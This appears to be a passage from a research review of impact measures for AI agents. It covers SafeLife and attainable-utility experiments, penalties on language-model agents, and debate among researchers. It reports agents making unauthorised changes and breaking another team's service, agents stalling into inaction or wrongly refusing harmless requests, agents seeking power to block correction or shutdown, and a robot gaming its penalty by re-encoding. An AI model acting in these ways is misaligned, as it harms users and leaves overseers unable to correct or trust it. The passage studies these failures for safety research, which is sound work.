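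Some boards also had spawners, cells that create living neighbours at random. On these boards, the penalty caused the kind of interference that Krakovna and colleagues had found with the sushi belt. At λ = 0.5, the agents removed nearly as many red cells as before, but they took 988 steps on average instead of 131. They also disrupted the random growth, because every new cell counted as a change from the starting state, and their disturbance of it rose from 0.09 to 0.91. At λ = 1.5, the agents did almost nothing, so they caused almost no side effects on green cells.

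The exit task had the worst results. Even a mild penalty weight of 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64.0% to 6.7%, and side effects did not fall (the small rise in the table is well within the spread between levels). These boards are full of patterns that move or grow by themselves, so the agent receives a large, seemingly random penalty soon after each level begins, whatever it does. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that this noise drowned out the reward for the task. The agents' skill was also fragile even without a penalty, since they had no memory and easily got caught in loops at obstacles.

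Wainwright and Eckersley concluded that safety and performance trade off against each other, but their figures for changing boards are mainly evidence against one crude measure. An agent that is penalized for changes it didn't cause will lose performance without becoming any safer, and a better baseline should avoid part of that loss.

### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested this in 2020 by applying AUP, the penalty on changes in how well an agent could pursue other goals, to four SafeLife tasks. They used a single auxiliary reward that nobody had designed. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a small neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a further million steps learning to pursue that reward. It then learned the main task while the impact weight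 λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

For comparison, Turner and colleagues trained agents with the same learning algorithm and no penalty. They also trained agents with a penalty like Wainwright and Eckersley's, on differences from the starting board. They tested each agent on the same eight random levels it had trained on, so the results provide little evidence about how it would behave on new levels.

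| Task | AUP's task reward, compared with no penalty | AUP's side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells (append-still-easy) | slightly higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns (prune-still-easy) | about the same | about 75% |
| Create patterns, more green cells (append-still) | lower | 63% |
| Create patterns, random growth (append-spawn) | 111% | 39% |

AUP did best on append-spawn, where the board changes by itself. It earned 11% more reward than the agent with no penalty, caused 61% fewer side effects and finished in two-thirds of the time. The agent with the starting-board penalty wandered on this task and usually earned nothing. But on append-still, AUP earned less reward than the agent with no penalty and took about 780 steps per level instead of 472.

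The starting-board penalty prevented more side effects than AUP on prune-still-easy and append-still, although it earned less reward on both. On a static board, any change to a green cell is a change from the start, so the penalty closely tracks the side-effect score. It does not have this advantage when the board changes by itself.

AUP costs less task reward because it charges little for changes the agent can undo. Turner and colleagues proved a bound on this. Suppose the agent can get from one state to another, and back again, in at most k steps each way. For any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 per step, the best total it could attain then differs between the two states by at most

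(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

The discount factor was 0.97, so a change the agent can reverse in three steps shifts the attainable total by at most 2.9, while an irreversible change can shift it by up to 33.3. An AUP agent can therefore push a crate aside with little penalty, whereas a penalty on differences from the starting state counts every changed cell in full.

In a second experiment, Turner and colleagues varied AUP's settings on fresh sets of append-still-easy levels. With the default settings, the agent earned 98% of the reward that agents earned without a penalty and caused just over half the side effects. This is a weaker safety result than the 28% in the table, and AUP's performance seems to depend a good deal on which levels the agent gets. Raising the final impact weight λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and as Turner and colleagues raised it further, up to 5, the agent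 stopped moving entirely.

Task reward doesn't measure the extra training time that an impact penalty can require. Training an AUP agent took 8 hours on a GPU, compared with 6 for an agent with no penalty, partly because the AUP agent has to learn a second goal before it can start learning the task.

### How can a penalty raise performance?

The reward R₀ in the inequality above is the highest task reward that any plan can earn, so no penalty can raise an agent's reward above it. For an agent that always finds the best plan, a penalty either lowers task reward or leaves it unchanged.

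Trained agents start with more or less random behaviour, adjust it a little at a time, and usually finish training well short of the best possible performance. A penalty changes which adjustments they make, and may happen to improve the result. For this reason, Turner and colleagues argue that the trade-off Wainwright and Eckersley described may hold for optimal policies but not necessarily for learned ones.

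They suggest that AUP's penalty worked as reward shaping, which means adding small extra rewards that guide an agent towards a goal it would otherwise take long to find, such as a point for every step that brings a robot closer to the door. As evidence, they note that once the main training began, the AUP agents learned faster than the agents with no penalty had. On append-still-easy, the AUP agents had caught up by step 2.5 million, even though their main training didn't start until step 1.1 million.

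This explanation is puzzling, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, because shaping usually requires the designer to know the task, but the auxiliary reward came from random wandering. Their experiments don't isolate the cause, and they leave open how much shaping occurs. The benefit is also unreliable, given the result on append-still. If the shaping hypothesis is right, the benefit should shrink as training methods improve, because an agent with a nearly optimal plan has little to gain from guidance.

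A penalty can also reduce capability more than the algebra predicts while the agent is still learning. The do-nothing threshold depends on the best plan available, but an agent early in training hasn't found that plan. If the plans it knows earn almost nothing, even a small penalty weight is enough to stop it from acting, and then it won't discover anything better. Turner and colleagues therefore raised λ gradually. They write that if side effects are penalized too heavily too soon, the agent has no time to adapt and chooses to do nothing.

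### Penalties on language-model agents

Researchers have since tried penalties on agents built from language models. These penalties mostly apply to harms or actions that a designer has listed, which makes them simpler than impact measures, but they have the same thresholds.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They used fixed rules to check every command and deduct points for destructive ones, such as deleting a database. Training with this penalty reduced the average number of rule violations per task from 3.71 to 0.66. The model also issued about three times as many productive commands, so the penalty did not make it passive.

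The penalty's effect on capability is less clear. The model completed 12.2% of tasks without the penalty and 9.7% with it. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it could be chance. But it is also a fifth of the model's successes, and a model that fails nearly nine tasks in ten has little performance to lose. So although the experiment is good evidence that the penalty reduced harm, it is weak evidence that it did so without reducing capability.

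Li and Shi also tried training with a penalty and no task reward. Success fell to zero in every run, a result they call the inaction trap. Without a task reward, G is zero for every plan, so the do-nothing threshold is at its minimum of zero, and any weight above that makes inaction the best choice.

Hard tasks can bring a model close to this trap even when success earns a reward. Li and Shi used a training method in which the model attempts each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored above the average. When every attempt fails, the scores differ only in the penalty. The model then learns only to break fewer rules, and the easiest way to do that is to stop acting. Li and Shi got reliable results by adding a bonus for the correct alternative to each forbidden action and showing the model a few examples of good behaviour at the start. They also phased out the penalty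 and the bonus once the model had learned the rules.

A small penalty can also eliminate a behavior. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, gave a model a document of safety rules that it could look up before answering. Training made the model look up the rules too often, so they tried deducting 0.1 points each time it did so for a sensitive but harmless prompt, where a good answer could earn 1.5 points. They expected the model to become selective, but within 50 training steps it had stopped consulting the rules on those prompts altogether.

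The threshold explains how so small a deduction could do this, because it depends on how much the action adds to the reward, not on the size of the whole reward. If the model would have answered nearly as well without the rules, looking them up adds less than 0.1 points on average, so the best policy is never to do it. Avoiding the rules reduced performance modestly. The model's average score on reasoning tests fell from 76.5 to 74.5, and it wrongly refused 5.5% of harmless requests instead of 4.4%. Wang and colleagues had more success with a method that leaves the reward unchanged and gives more weight in training to whichever behaviour is rarer. It raised the reasoning score to 79.1, although wrongful refusals also rose, to 6.0%.

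Designers may not have to fix the weight λ in advance. Overman and Bayati adjust it while the agent is in use, and in text games their agent earned less reward as they lowered the permitted rate of violations.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* contains the most detailed figures on how a penalty changes what agents do. In its experiments, two language-model agents share a code repository. One needs a change to a file that the other owns, and the reviewer who should approve it is unavailable. The owner can make the change as a favour. On the tasks set up as traps, the obvious way to do this breaks a service that belongs to an absent team, but there is always a safe way. The penalty took points off the agents' scores for harmful favours, which made favours safer but also rarer. Each condition had 200 tasks, so the reported percentages correspond to the following counts.

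| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Harmless | Tasks the requester completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 87 | 77.5% |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 | 70.5% |
| Feedback: errors and the files edited | 165 | 42 | 123 | 83.0% |
| Feedback: the edit that caused the error | 174 | 36 | 138 | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. Overall there were 34 fewer harmful favours, 20 more harmless ones and 14 more tasks with no favour. *The Helpful Agent Problem* gives an example of each increase. In one task, an owner without the penalty raised a size limit for every service in the repository, while an owner with the penalty added a separate limit for the service that needed it. In another, an owner without the penalty made a harmless change, while an owner with the penalty approved of the same change but never made it, leaving the requester to ask an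 absent administrator.

The last two rows of the table suggest that much of this loss was unnecessary. There, the agents lost no points for harm and only received a report of what their earlier changes had broken. Harm fell about as far as it did with the penalty, and the agents helped each other more than before. The agents in the penalty condition also received repeated feedback about harm, so the deduction itself may have contributed little to safety. All these runs used one model, though. Every trap also had a safe way out, so the runs can't show how much capability a penalty takes away when a useful job requires a large change.

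Models with similar task success can also differ in how much harm they do when no penalty is applied. *Task Success Is Not Enough* found that, on its office benchmark, the rate of unauthorised changes differed by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed similar shares of their tasks. Its figures for the 156 unambiguous tasks imply that DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal in 131 and GPT-5.4 in 132. DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 20 of those tasks and GPT-5.4 in 3. DeepSeek's extra changes evidently didn't help it reach more goals, so a penalty that removed only those changes would have had little effect on its success rate.

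## Can an impact measure be safe, useful and independent of human values?

The office benchmark's designers had a list of permitted changes, but impact measures are meant for settings where nobody has one. From 2018, several researchers debated online whether a measure could work without information about what people want, or whether the loss of capability was unavoidable in principle.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summed up the pessimists' case in March 2019. Ideally, an impact measure would be objective (independent of human values), safe (preventing every catastrophic outcome) and useful (leaving the AI able to do worthwhile things), but Shah thought it was hard to have all three. He expected a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two, and said that work on impact measures had not yet dealt with it. Krakovna credited Shah with this point when she spoke to AXRP in 2021,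 and said she largely agreed. She thought a useful measure that takes no account of human values was probably impossible.

### A cure and a catastrophe of the same size

Suppose an AI system that works on infectious diseases could either end a disease that affects a hundred million people or give a hundred million people a new one. An impact measure with no information about human values scores both plans at 50. An impact limit of 60 permits both plans, and a limit of 40 rules out both. Penalizing impact with a weight λ doesn't help either, because each plan loses 50λ points.

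The penalty takes 50λ points off both plans, so only the task reward can separate them, as it separates the omelette from the vase. But designers add an impact penalty because they suspect that the task reward is wrong. If the reward is right, the system chooses the cure even without a penalty. If it wrongly favours the new disease, the penalty still leaves the new disease ahead of the cure.

On AXRP, Krakovna gave a smaller example, which she attributed to Stuart Armstrong. A robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill matters if the water was special in some way, but not if it was ordinary. Only someone who knows what the owner wanted the water for can tell whether the spill matters.

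Shah's example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. If people had cared a great deal about being better than machines at games, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even with the same physical effects. Turner replied that a low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it later, for instance by switching it off. He also doubted that people have goals that a single defeat would ruin forever. Shah accepted that the example was extreme, but asked whether the same reasoning would let an agent break a vase, since the owner could buy another. Turner said it would, if breaking vases was the agent's task. When vases can be replaced, AUP penalises breaking one only slightly, though still enough to make a robot go around a vase it has no reason to break. AUP therefore protects the ability to have a vase, but gives no special protection to an heirloom unless an auxiliary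 reward depends on that particular vase.

The argument from equal impact works only if some catastrophes have no more impact than the plans people need. If every catastrophe scored above 100 and every useful plan below 60, any limit between 60 and 100 would be both safe and useful. Shah said that he hadn't proved that the scores overlap and didn't expect everyone to believe it, but he wanted the designer of any new measure to explain why the argument failed for that measure. Turner urged caution about such sweeping claims, because several problems with impact measures had looked impossible until someone solved them. He also said he had probably spent no more than five minutes thinking about how to make AUP less restrictive.

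### Turner's requirements

In 2018, Turner had published a list of sixteen requirements for an impact measure. They fall into five groups.

| Group | What Turner required |
|---|---|
| Independence | The measure works for any task, in any environment and with any way of representing the world. It doesn't depend on human values. |
| Sensitivity | The penalty grows with the size of a change and with how hard it is to reverse. |
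| Human control | The measure never makes the agent harder to correct. A plan counts as high-impact if it would do damage when someone switches the agent off halfway. Designers can be confident beforehand of the most impact the measure allows. |
| Incentives | The agent has no reason to undo its own results, stop other people from changing things, get others to do damage for it, or escape the penalty by building a successor. |
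| Form | The measure expresses one natural concept, needs no ad hoc patches, is practical to compute and resists exploitation without a list of every way it could fail. |

Turner wanted impact measures to be independent of human values because such measures matter most when designers have failed to give an AI system the right values. A measure that relied on the same learned values would fail at the same time.

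Shah pointed out that nothing on the list required the agent to be able to do anything. Suppose the best possible result of a task is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0, and everything except doing nothing carries a penalty of 2. Any plan that involves acting then scores at most 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent always does nothing. Shah judged that this penalty met every requirement except being a natural concept, counting sensitivity to size as satisfied because the agent would never do anything large. Turner answered that failing one requirement was enough to rule the penalty out. Shah replied that what seems natural is a matter of taste, and that he found the constant penalty more natural than AUP's penalty on gains in ability. Shah had the stronger argument, because the constant penalty's uselessness is not a matter of taste, and a list of requirements should exclude it for that reason.

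Turner also said that nobody had named a goal AUP could not pursue in some low-impact way. Shah tentatively offered a counterexample, designing a robot to care for the elderly. People might use such a design to build a dangerous AI, so he expected an impact measure either to block it or to also allow some catastrophic plan. Neither tested the example.

### Do catastrophes destroy options?

Turner's main defence was that catastrophes share a feature, the agent gaining power, that a measure can detect without knowing human values. A capable agent with the wrong goal tends to seek power because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and almost impossible to achieve once the agent is switched off. Turner thought that this tendency was mainly what made such an agent dangerous. Because power helps with nearly every goal, AUP's random auxiliary rewards should detect an agent that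 is gaining it.

Limiting an agent also lets people correct their mistakes. As Turner told AXRP (2021), designers start with a partial goal, such as crossing a room or making widgets, that doesn't account for breaking things or interfering with others. They then watch what the agent does and revise the goal. This fails if the agent changes the world so much that even a corrected agent couldn't give people what they want, or if it gains enough power to block correction. AUP is meant to prevent both, so that the first version of the goal doesn't have to be right.

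This defence partly answers the case of the two diseases. A new disease leaves people less able to do most things, and a cure leaves them more able. A measure that penalises only losses could therefore favour the cure, provided that the agent's own options change in the same direction as everyone else's. However, AUP penalises gains as well as losses, which restrains power-seeking but also removes the cure's advantage.

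Other critics described harms that destroy few options. One pointed out that an agent could cause extreme suffering, perhaps as part of an extortion scheme, while changing little in the physical world. Turner expected AUP to discourage this, because people who found out would switch the agent off and AUP would penalise any power the agent gained by extortion. But he also said that the main aim was recovery afterwards and that preventing temporary harm was a bonus. Wei Dai, another participant, argued that if AUP prevents only catastrophes, an AI that is safe only because of AUP isn't safe enough for ordinary work such as inventing a better widget. People could justify the lesser harms it might do only if the work itself reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

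Paul Christiano doubted that catastrophe would look like one large impact. He thought it more likely that AI would make the world change faster and grow more complex until people could no longer steer it. He asked in what sense the terrible outcomes would involve more impact than the help people would want from AI in managing that world, such as designing agreements and improving institutions. Turner replied that a good measure would limit how far each agent could push the world, which might slow the process down. For that to work, the combined effect of many agents must not exceed the sum of their separate limits. Turner said a good measure would achieve this but did not show that AUP does. Even if it did, a million agents with small limits could together have a very large impact.

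### Which changes should count?

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, doubted that a measure could pick out the relevant changes without human help. Any computer that does important work gives off heat, which moves the air and alters future weather. People who wait for its results do things at different times, so they meet different people and have different children. Filan thought that designers would have to describe the world in nearly the way people do when they judge which outcomes are better. He suspected that with that description, designers could teach the AI human values directly and do without an impact measure.

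Interviewing Krakovna on AXRP, Filan asked what separates a butterfly that changes next year's weather from someone who deliberately sends a hurricane to a major city, apart from our caring about one and not the other. One partial answer, which Lindner and colleagues take from a suggestion by Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare how likely each outcome is if the agent acts with how likely it is if the agent follows the baseline, averaging over all outside disturbances. A robot that crosses a room may change next year's weather, but the chance of a hurricane in any given city stays about the same, whereas deliberately sending one there raises that chance enormously. The method can therefore separate chaotic accidents from intended effects without using human values, although Lindner and colleagues knew of no one who had implemented it. But it would still give steering a hurricane away from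 a city about as high an impact score as steering one towards it.

Krakovna described an agent that deliberately exploits such small causes, giving a man called Charlie apricots for breakfast instead of the biscuits he wants because this will change how he votes. If the measure ignores these effects, the agent can use them to have a large impact without penalty, but a measure that counts them may create other strange incentives. She suggested requiring agents to act in ways that people can understand, which would make the breakfast scheme harder to carry out, but she did not know whether this would work.

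Turner responded to worries about irrelevant changes by saying that AUP doesn't compare states of the world. In the version he proposed in 2018, each auxiliary goal scores sequences of the agent's own actions and observations, so nobody has to decide which objects the world contains. But another critic imagined an agent playing Go online against a human friend. The agent permanently replaces the friend with a simple program but keeps the friend's name on the screen. It can no longer win a game against the friend, but a goal that scores only its later observations registers no loss. Turner thought the problem was which time steps the formula counted, and he expected to fix it. More generally, though, a penalty that relies on the agent's observations may miss changes that the agent cannot observe.

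### Vaniver's objection

The forum writer Vaniver argued that even a good impact measure would do little to make the rest of alignment easier. Splitting a problem in two helps if each half can be solved without the other, and Vaniver thought this was not true of impact. Someone who already knew how to align an AI would probably use something like an impact measure, much as a polite person walks down a pavement without startling the birds, but Vaniver did not think that working out the measure first would help them learn how to align one.

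Vaniver's favourite argument for this was that people want some side effects. An agent that minimises all side effects also minimises the good ones, and it is hard to distinguish side effects from ordinary consequences of the task. Giving the agent a goal to maximise and a penalty to keep low works only if the designer specifies both correctly.

Krakovna thought that independence from human values was not very important in itself. The relevant test, in her view, was whether an impact measure is easier to design than a full account of what people value. She told AXRP that research on side effects aims at a minimal form of value alignment, since it may be easier to capture roughly what people don't want than exactly what they do.

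How much easier it is to specify an impact measure than human values depends on the setting. Suppose a designer has listed ten features of a house and decided how much each one matters. If the features matter independently, the designer only has to add whether more or less of each is better to get a simple account of the owner's values. Most of that account is already specified, as Vaniver and Filan would expect. The missing information matters less if, as Amodei and colleagues assumed, people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. That assumption fails when the surroundings could be improved. For example, if the chemical plant described by Lindner and colleagues could capture carbon dioxide at no cost, it should do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it.

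Vaniver did see some value in the research, because relative reachability had shown how much a description of the world must reflect human values before counting states is meaningful. That suggested teaching an AI how different two outcomes are instead of which is better, but Vaniver doubted that this would remove the main difficulty.

### Adding some human information

A view between the two camps is that a measure needs some human information, but much less than a full account of values. One of several places this information can enter is the description of states. Krakovna wants this description to be as coarse as possible while still separating any two situations that people value differently. A description with only one state is too coarse to distinguish a green vase from a red one, while one that tracks every air molecule includes too much irrelevant detail. She hopes that a household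 robot trained on tasks people give it will learn suitable features, and that designers can then define impact using those features. Limiting the robot to what people notice would be a mistake, because they might not notice a poisonous gas.

Human judgement can also enter through the weights on different states or tasks, and the baseline may require it too. If an agent finds a cure for cancer, people want to keep the consequences, including the patients' longer lives and what they do with them. If it builds a nuclear power station, people want the electricity but not the pollution. Krakovna told AXRP that a measure might need information about human preferences to treat these cases differently, and called the question open.

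An AI can also learn some of this information without anyone writing it down. Lindner and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Shah and others that infers what people care about from how they have left their surroundings. For example, an intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have been careful to avoid it. In other work they describe, the system asks a human overseer which features of the environment it may change.

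With all these methods, a mistake about human values can affect both the task reward and the penalty, which is the shared failure Turner wanted to avoid. Lindner and colleagues consider specifying the value of side effects an open problem. Krakovna was unsure whether a measure built this way would be easier to get right than a full account of values, but she thought keeping it separate might help because people could inspect the part of the reward that penalizes impact.

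Some human judgement already affects AUP through the off switch. Suppose an agent could earn 100 on some auxiliary goal if it stays on and nothing if people switch it off. If an action raises the chance of a shutdown from 1% to 3%, the agent's expected total falls from 99 to 97, and AUP penalises the drop. The agent therefore tends to avoid actions that would alarm people into switching it off. Shah welcomed this effect, but said that if it was strong, he would call AUP a way of learning values rather than an impact measure. Turner replied that nobody has to supply any learned values. So they disagreed partly about what "independent of human values" means.

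However, the off switch is a limited source of information. For example, it gives the agent no reason to stop an asteroid that people want stopped. Shah also pointed out that if every unfamiliar action makes people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, AUP will discourage useful actions along with harmful ones.

Lindner and colleagues suggest a more direct way to involve people. The agent could ask its designer for feedback when the impact score is high, instead of subtracting the score from the reward. A measure that scores the cure and the new disease equally would then be good enough, because a person would review both plans and could approve one and reject the other. This takes people's time, and it protects them only if they understand the plan they are approving.

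### Four uses for an impact measure

Whether the three-way tension matters depends on what the measure is for. Matthew Barnett, who was sympathetic to the research, distinguished four uses.

The first use is as a temporary restraint on an AI that is still learning human values. In Barnett's example, the AI starts with laundry and dishes, and the penalty shrinks as evidence accumulates, until the AI is ready to run a company. Shah's objection mostly doesn't apply to this use, because the loss of usefulness is temporary and the measure can draw on what the AI has learned so far. But someone has to decide when the AI has learned enough, and lifting the penalty too early removes the protection.

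Barnett's second use for an impact penalty is as a precaution while developers train and test a system whose goals they don't yet trust. The penalty would not apply to the finished product. The case for this use remains strong because a system under test doesn't have to accomplish much. But good behaviour under a penalty is limited evidence of how the system will behave without one. Barnett also found it hard to picture exactly how developers would apply the penalty during training.

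The objection is most serious for the third use, permanently limiting a finished AI to a narrow task or to answering questions. Here the measure has to prevent catastrophes while keeping the AI useful. Answering questions is the most promising case, because the AI's direct effects can be small. Turner hoped that low-impact systems of this kind could help researchers solve the rest of alignment, but he acknowledged that acting on their answers would not be low-impact. Barnett added that such systems might be unable to compete with AIs that have no impact penalty.

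The fourth use is to help researchers think more clearly about what it means for an AI to affect people. The objection doesn't apply to this use, because nobody has to deploy the measure. Barnett conceded that people can say almost any research clears up confusion, so this is no particular reason to study impact first. Krakovna made a stronger case on AXRP, saying that work on impact measures had exposed trade-offs that will also arise in reward functions learned from people, where they would be harder to see. She also warned that deploying a measure could give people a false sense of security and lead them to omit better safeguards.

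### How Turner's view changed

Turner moved somewhat towards the pessimists' view. He came to think Shah's three properties were about right, and by July 2020 he no longer endorsed his own sixteen requirements for judging impact measures. He also suggested, with low confidence, that a measure might be able to offer any two of large effects, no prescribed description of the world, and few assumptions about human values, but not all three. AUP might achieve small good effects without a prescribed description or many assumptions about values. For large effects, Turner thought designers might have to supply a description of the world, though perhaps still not much information about human preferences.

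Turner did not give up on a measure independent of human values. At the end of a later series of posts, he proposed penalising an agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal, so that it would have to do the task without gaining power. One critic, who did not expect this version to work well, objected that nobody had tested it. Turner thought there was a decent chance that the idea had no simple, airtight implementation.

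By then he was not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He thought competition would tempt developers to weaken or drop the penalty. If they knew how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, the first developer to do this could cause the catastrophe the others had avoided. He also shared Christiano's worry about gradual loss of control. He was most enthusiastic about the fourth of Barnett's four uses.

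In October 2024, Turner wrote that AI had developed differently from how he had imagined. He found it hard to believe that a robot built on a large language model would understand that its owner wanted a clean room and still break the vases to finish sooner. He thought it would more likely break them by accident, because it failed to predict the effects of its movements. He said that his work on low impact had not yet mattered for advanced AI, but that AUP might one day help train language-model agents to check with people before taking drastic actions, though simply asking them to check might be enough. The unauthorised changes on the 2026 office benchmark suggest that agents don't reliably check by default.

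## Does penalising impact narrow what an agent learns to represent?

An impact penalty sets no limit on an agent's internal code, so it can affect the agent's representations only indirectly. It could plausibly do so in three ways: the designer may measure impact in a very small code, the agent may see less of the world because it acts less, or the agent may have to represent more of the world to predict its side effects.

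No published study seems to have compared the representations of agents trained with and without an impact penalty. The available evidence comes from work on side effects that measured other things and from general research on how reinforcement learning shapes representations.

### Impact depends on the description

Every impact measure depends on a description of the world, as in Amodei and colleagues' example of the spinning fan. Designers often choose a small description to keep the calculation manageable. This choice affects the relative reachability penalty. In the room with two vases, a description that recorded each vase separately gave a penalty of 0.5 for one broken vase and 0.75 for two.

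Suppose the designer records only the robot's position and whether any vase is broken. There are then 4 × 2 = 8 states. Breaking the first vase makes four of them unreachable, which gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second vase doesn't change the recorded state, so the penalty stays at 0.5. The table also covers the earlier case in which the robot saves the left-hand vase, which was about to fall, but breaks the right-hand one.

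| Recorded besides the robot's position | States | One vase broken | Both broken | Left saved, right broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether any vase is broken | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| How many vases are broken | 12 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Which vases are broken | 16 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

More detail doesn't always give a better penalty. If the description only counts broken vases, each breakage adds the same penalty, whether it is the first or the twentieth. This removes the "what the hell effect" that remained when the description recorded each vase separately. But a count treats all vases as interchangeable, so the robot could swap a cheap vase for an heirloom without penalty.

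Irrelevant detail can also distort the penalty. Suppose the full description also records whether the carpet has a permanent footprint. There are now 32 states, and the robot's first step puts 16 of them out of reach. The penalty for that step is 0.5, the same as for breaking a vase before. If the robot then breaks a vase, the penalty rises by only 0.25.

In all these cases, the robot may still register every vase. The description limits what the penalty responds to, but the robot's cameras and steering software can use a much more detailed one.

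### Billions of coarse variables

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a description that is coarse about each thing but covers a vast number of things. They would divide all possible worlds into cells and treat any two worlds in the same cell as equivalent. Their example variables include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their penalties is the largest change that the AI makes to the probability of any cell:

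R = max | P(cell, if the AI is on) − P(cell, if the AI is off) |

They thought restraining a superintelligent AI would take millions if not billions of variables, so that it could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Variables too closely tied to the AI, such as its own electricity use, would have to be left out, although the electricity use of the whole county might be acceptable.

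A description can therefore be coarse and still be very expressive. A million yes-or-no variables give 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ cells, a number with about 300,000 digits.

But adding variables can also weaken this formula. Suppose an AI fixes the values of ten yes-or-no variables that would otherwise be coin tosses. If the description contains only those ten, R is about 0.999. If the designer adds ten more coin-toss variables that the AI doesn't affect, R falls to about 0.001, because every cell is improbable whatever the AI does. Adding up the sizes of the changes over all cells and halving the total, instead of taking the maximum, would give about 0.999 both times. Armstrong and Levinstein allowed for "softer" versions of the maximum.

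*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) describes Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal as requiring variables that measure properties people care about. Armstrong and Levinstein relied more on the number and variety of variables, and included some that few people care about, such as how fast Io rotates.

Lindner and colleagues accept that coarse features can keep irrelevant details out of the penalty. For example, a system that forecasts online sales doesn't need to model each customer. But chaotic effects, such as changes in the weather, could still show up in coarse features. An advanced AI might also change its own features to predict better, and the designer would no longer control how fine they are.

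Armstrong and Levinstein had the related worry that if the penalty's definition depends on how the AI processes its inputs, changing that processing could change the penalty. The penalty could then narrow a representation directly. For example, if a robot's impact measure uses the robot's own learned encoding, and training can alter that encoding, the robot can lower its penalty by encoding broken and intact vases the same way. Nobody seems to have observed this with an impact penalty. Designers can prevent it by freezing the encoding the measure uses before they apply the penalty.

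### Encoders of four sizes

Turner and colleagues took this precaution when they applied AUP to SafeLife. Their auxiliary reward came from an encoder, a small network that compressed each observation into one number. The encoder's input was a shrunken image of brightness values, while a full SafeLife screen contains 350 × 350 × 3 = 367,500 numbers.

The second experiment also included encoders that produced 4, 16 or 64 numbers. Each agent trained on 8, 16 or 32 levels, or on a new level every episode. When the encoder produced several numbers, the auxiliary reward was a randomly weighted sum of them, so the agent still had only one auxiliary score to preserve.

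Larger encoders, which give a more detailed code, mostly led to more side effects. Turner and colleagues found that the agent had more trouble learning to pursue the auxiliary rewards from larger encoders. Its estimates of how well it could pursue them were therefore probably poor, so penalising changes in those estimates would have partly penalised noise.

With the one-number encoder, the agent's task reward fell as the number of levels grew. Turner and colleagues suspected that one number could not properly describe so many levels. When every episode used a new level, the 16-number encoder showed some promise of reducing side effects considerably without lowering task reward.

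The structure of the code mattered as well as its size. In their main experiment, Turner and colleagues also tried replacing the trained encoder with a random weighted sum of the shrunken image's brightness values. This cut side effects by 48% on append-spawn, the task with random growth, but only slightly on the other three. The trained encoder cut them by 61% on append-spawn and generally did better on the other tasks.

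None of these results shows that a penalty narrowed a representation. Turner and colleagues trained the encoder only on observations from random wandering, and they finished before a new agent started learning the task with the penalty.

The new agent also chose its actions from the game's own internal state rather than the encoder's output, using a network the same size as the unpenalised agent's. An agent trained with a one-number penalty could therefore still have a detailed view of the board. Turner and colleagues did not examine what either network had learned to represent, so their experiment is evidence about how the choice of code affects the penalty, not about how the penalty affects what an agent learns to represent.

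### Effects the goal-setter never considered

A code learned from data can also contain more than its user knows. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, discuss software that plans actions using a model of which facts are true and how each action changes them. People have often written the model and the goal together, so the goal covers the facts in the model that matter. If the software learns the model from data, the person who sets the goal may not know which facts it contains, or exactly what they mean. For example, the model might have a category for small objects, but the user may not know how small an object must be to count.

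A model with a large vocabulary makes it easier to leave something important out of a goal, but it also lets a planner detect side effects that the user never thought of. The simplest way to limit these side effects is to choose the plan that changes the fewest facts.

In an example from the same research group, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil, which blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The goal involves only the factory. Because the model records which squares have oil on them, a planner can find a route on which the truck cleans up a few squares and leaves the animals a way through. A penalty calculated from a model without facts about oil could not have had this effect. The researchers wrote the model by hand, so the example doesn't show that a model learned from data would include the oil.

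Klassen and colleagues therefore want researchers to put more effort into learning effects that the task does not require. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) make a similar point about agents in general in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. Whether an agent can observe a side effect depends on its sensors and representation, and it may miss some side effects entirely. On this view, a narrow representation is a cause of side effects, and a designer who wants an impact penalty to work has a reason to broaden the representation.

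### Agents that act less see less

A penalty could narrow what an agent learns by limiting its experience, as with the robot that avoids the dining room. In the extreme case, an agent stops moving, as SafeLife agents did at high penalty weights, and gets few new observations to learn from.

Limited experience can also make the impact measure less accurate. In their grid worlds, Krakovna and colleagues estimated reachability only from the states and moves the agent had encountered, and initially treated every state as unreachable from every other. Suppose a robot using this method permanently locks the door to a dining room it has never entered. The program counts the room as unreachable both before and after, so the penalty is 0.

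Their experiments largely avoided this problem because the agents at first acted completely at random, whatever the penalty. The share of random actions then fell steadily to zero over 9,000 episodes, so the agents had seen much of their small worlds by the time the penalty controlled their behaviour. Real robots can't explore this way, because random actions can break things, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

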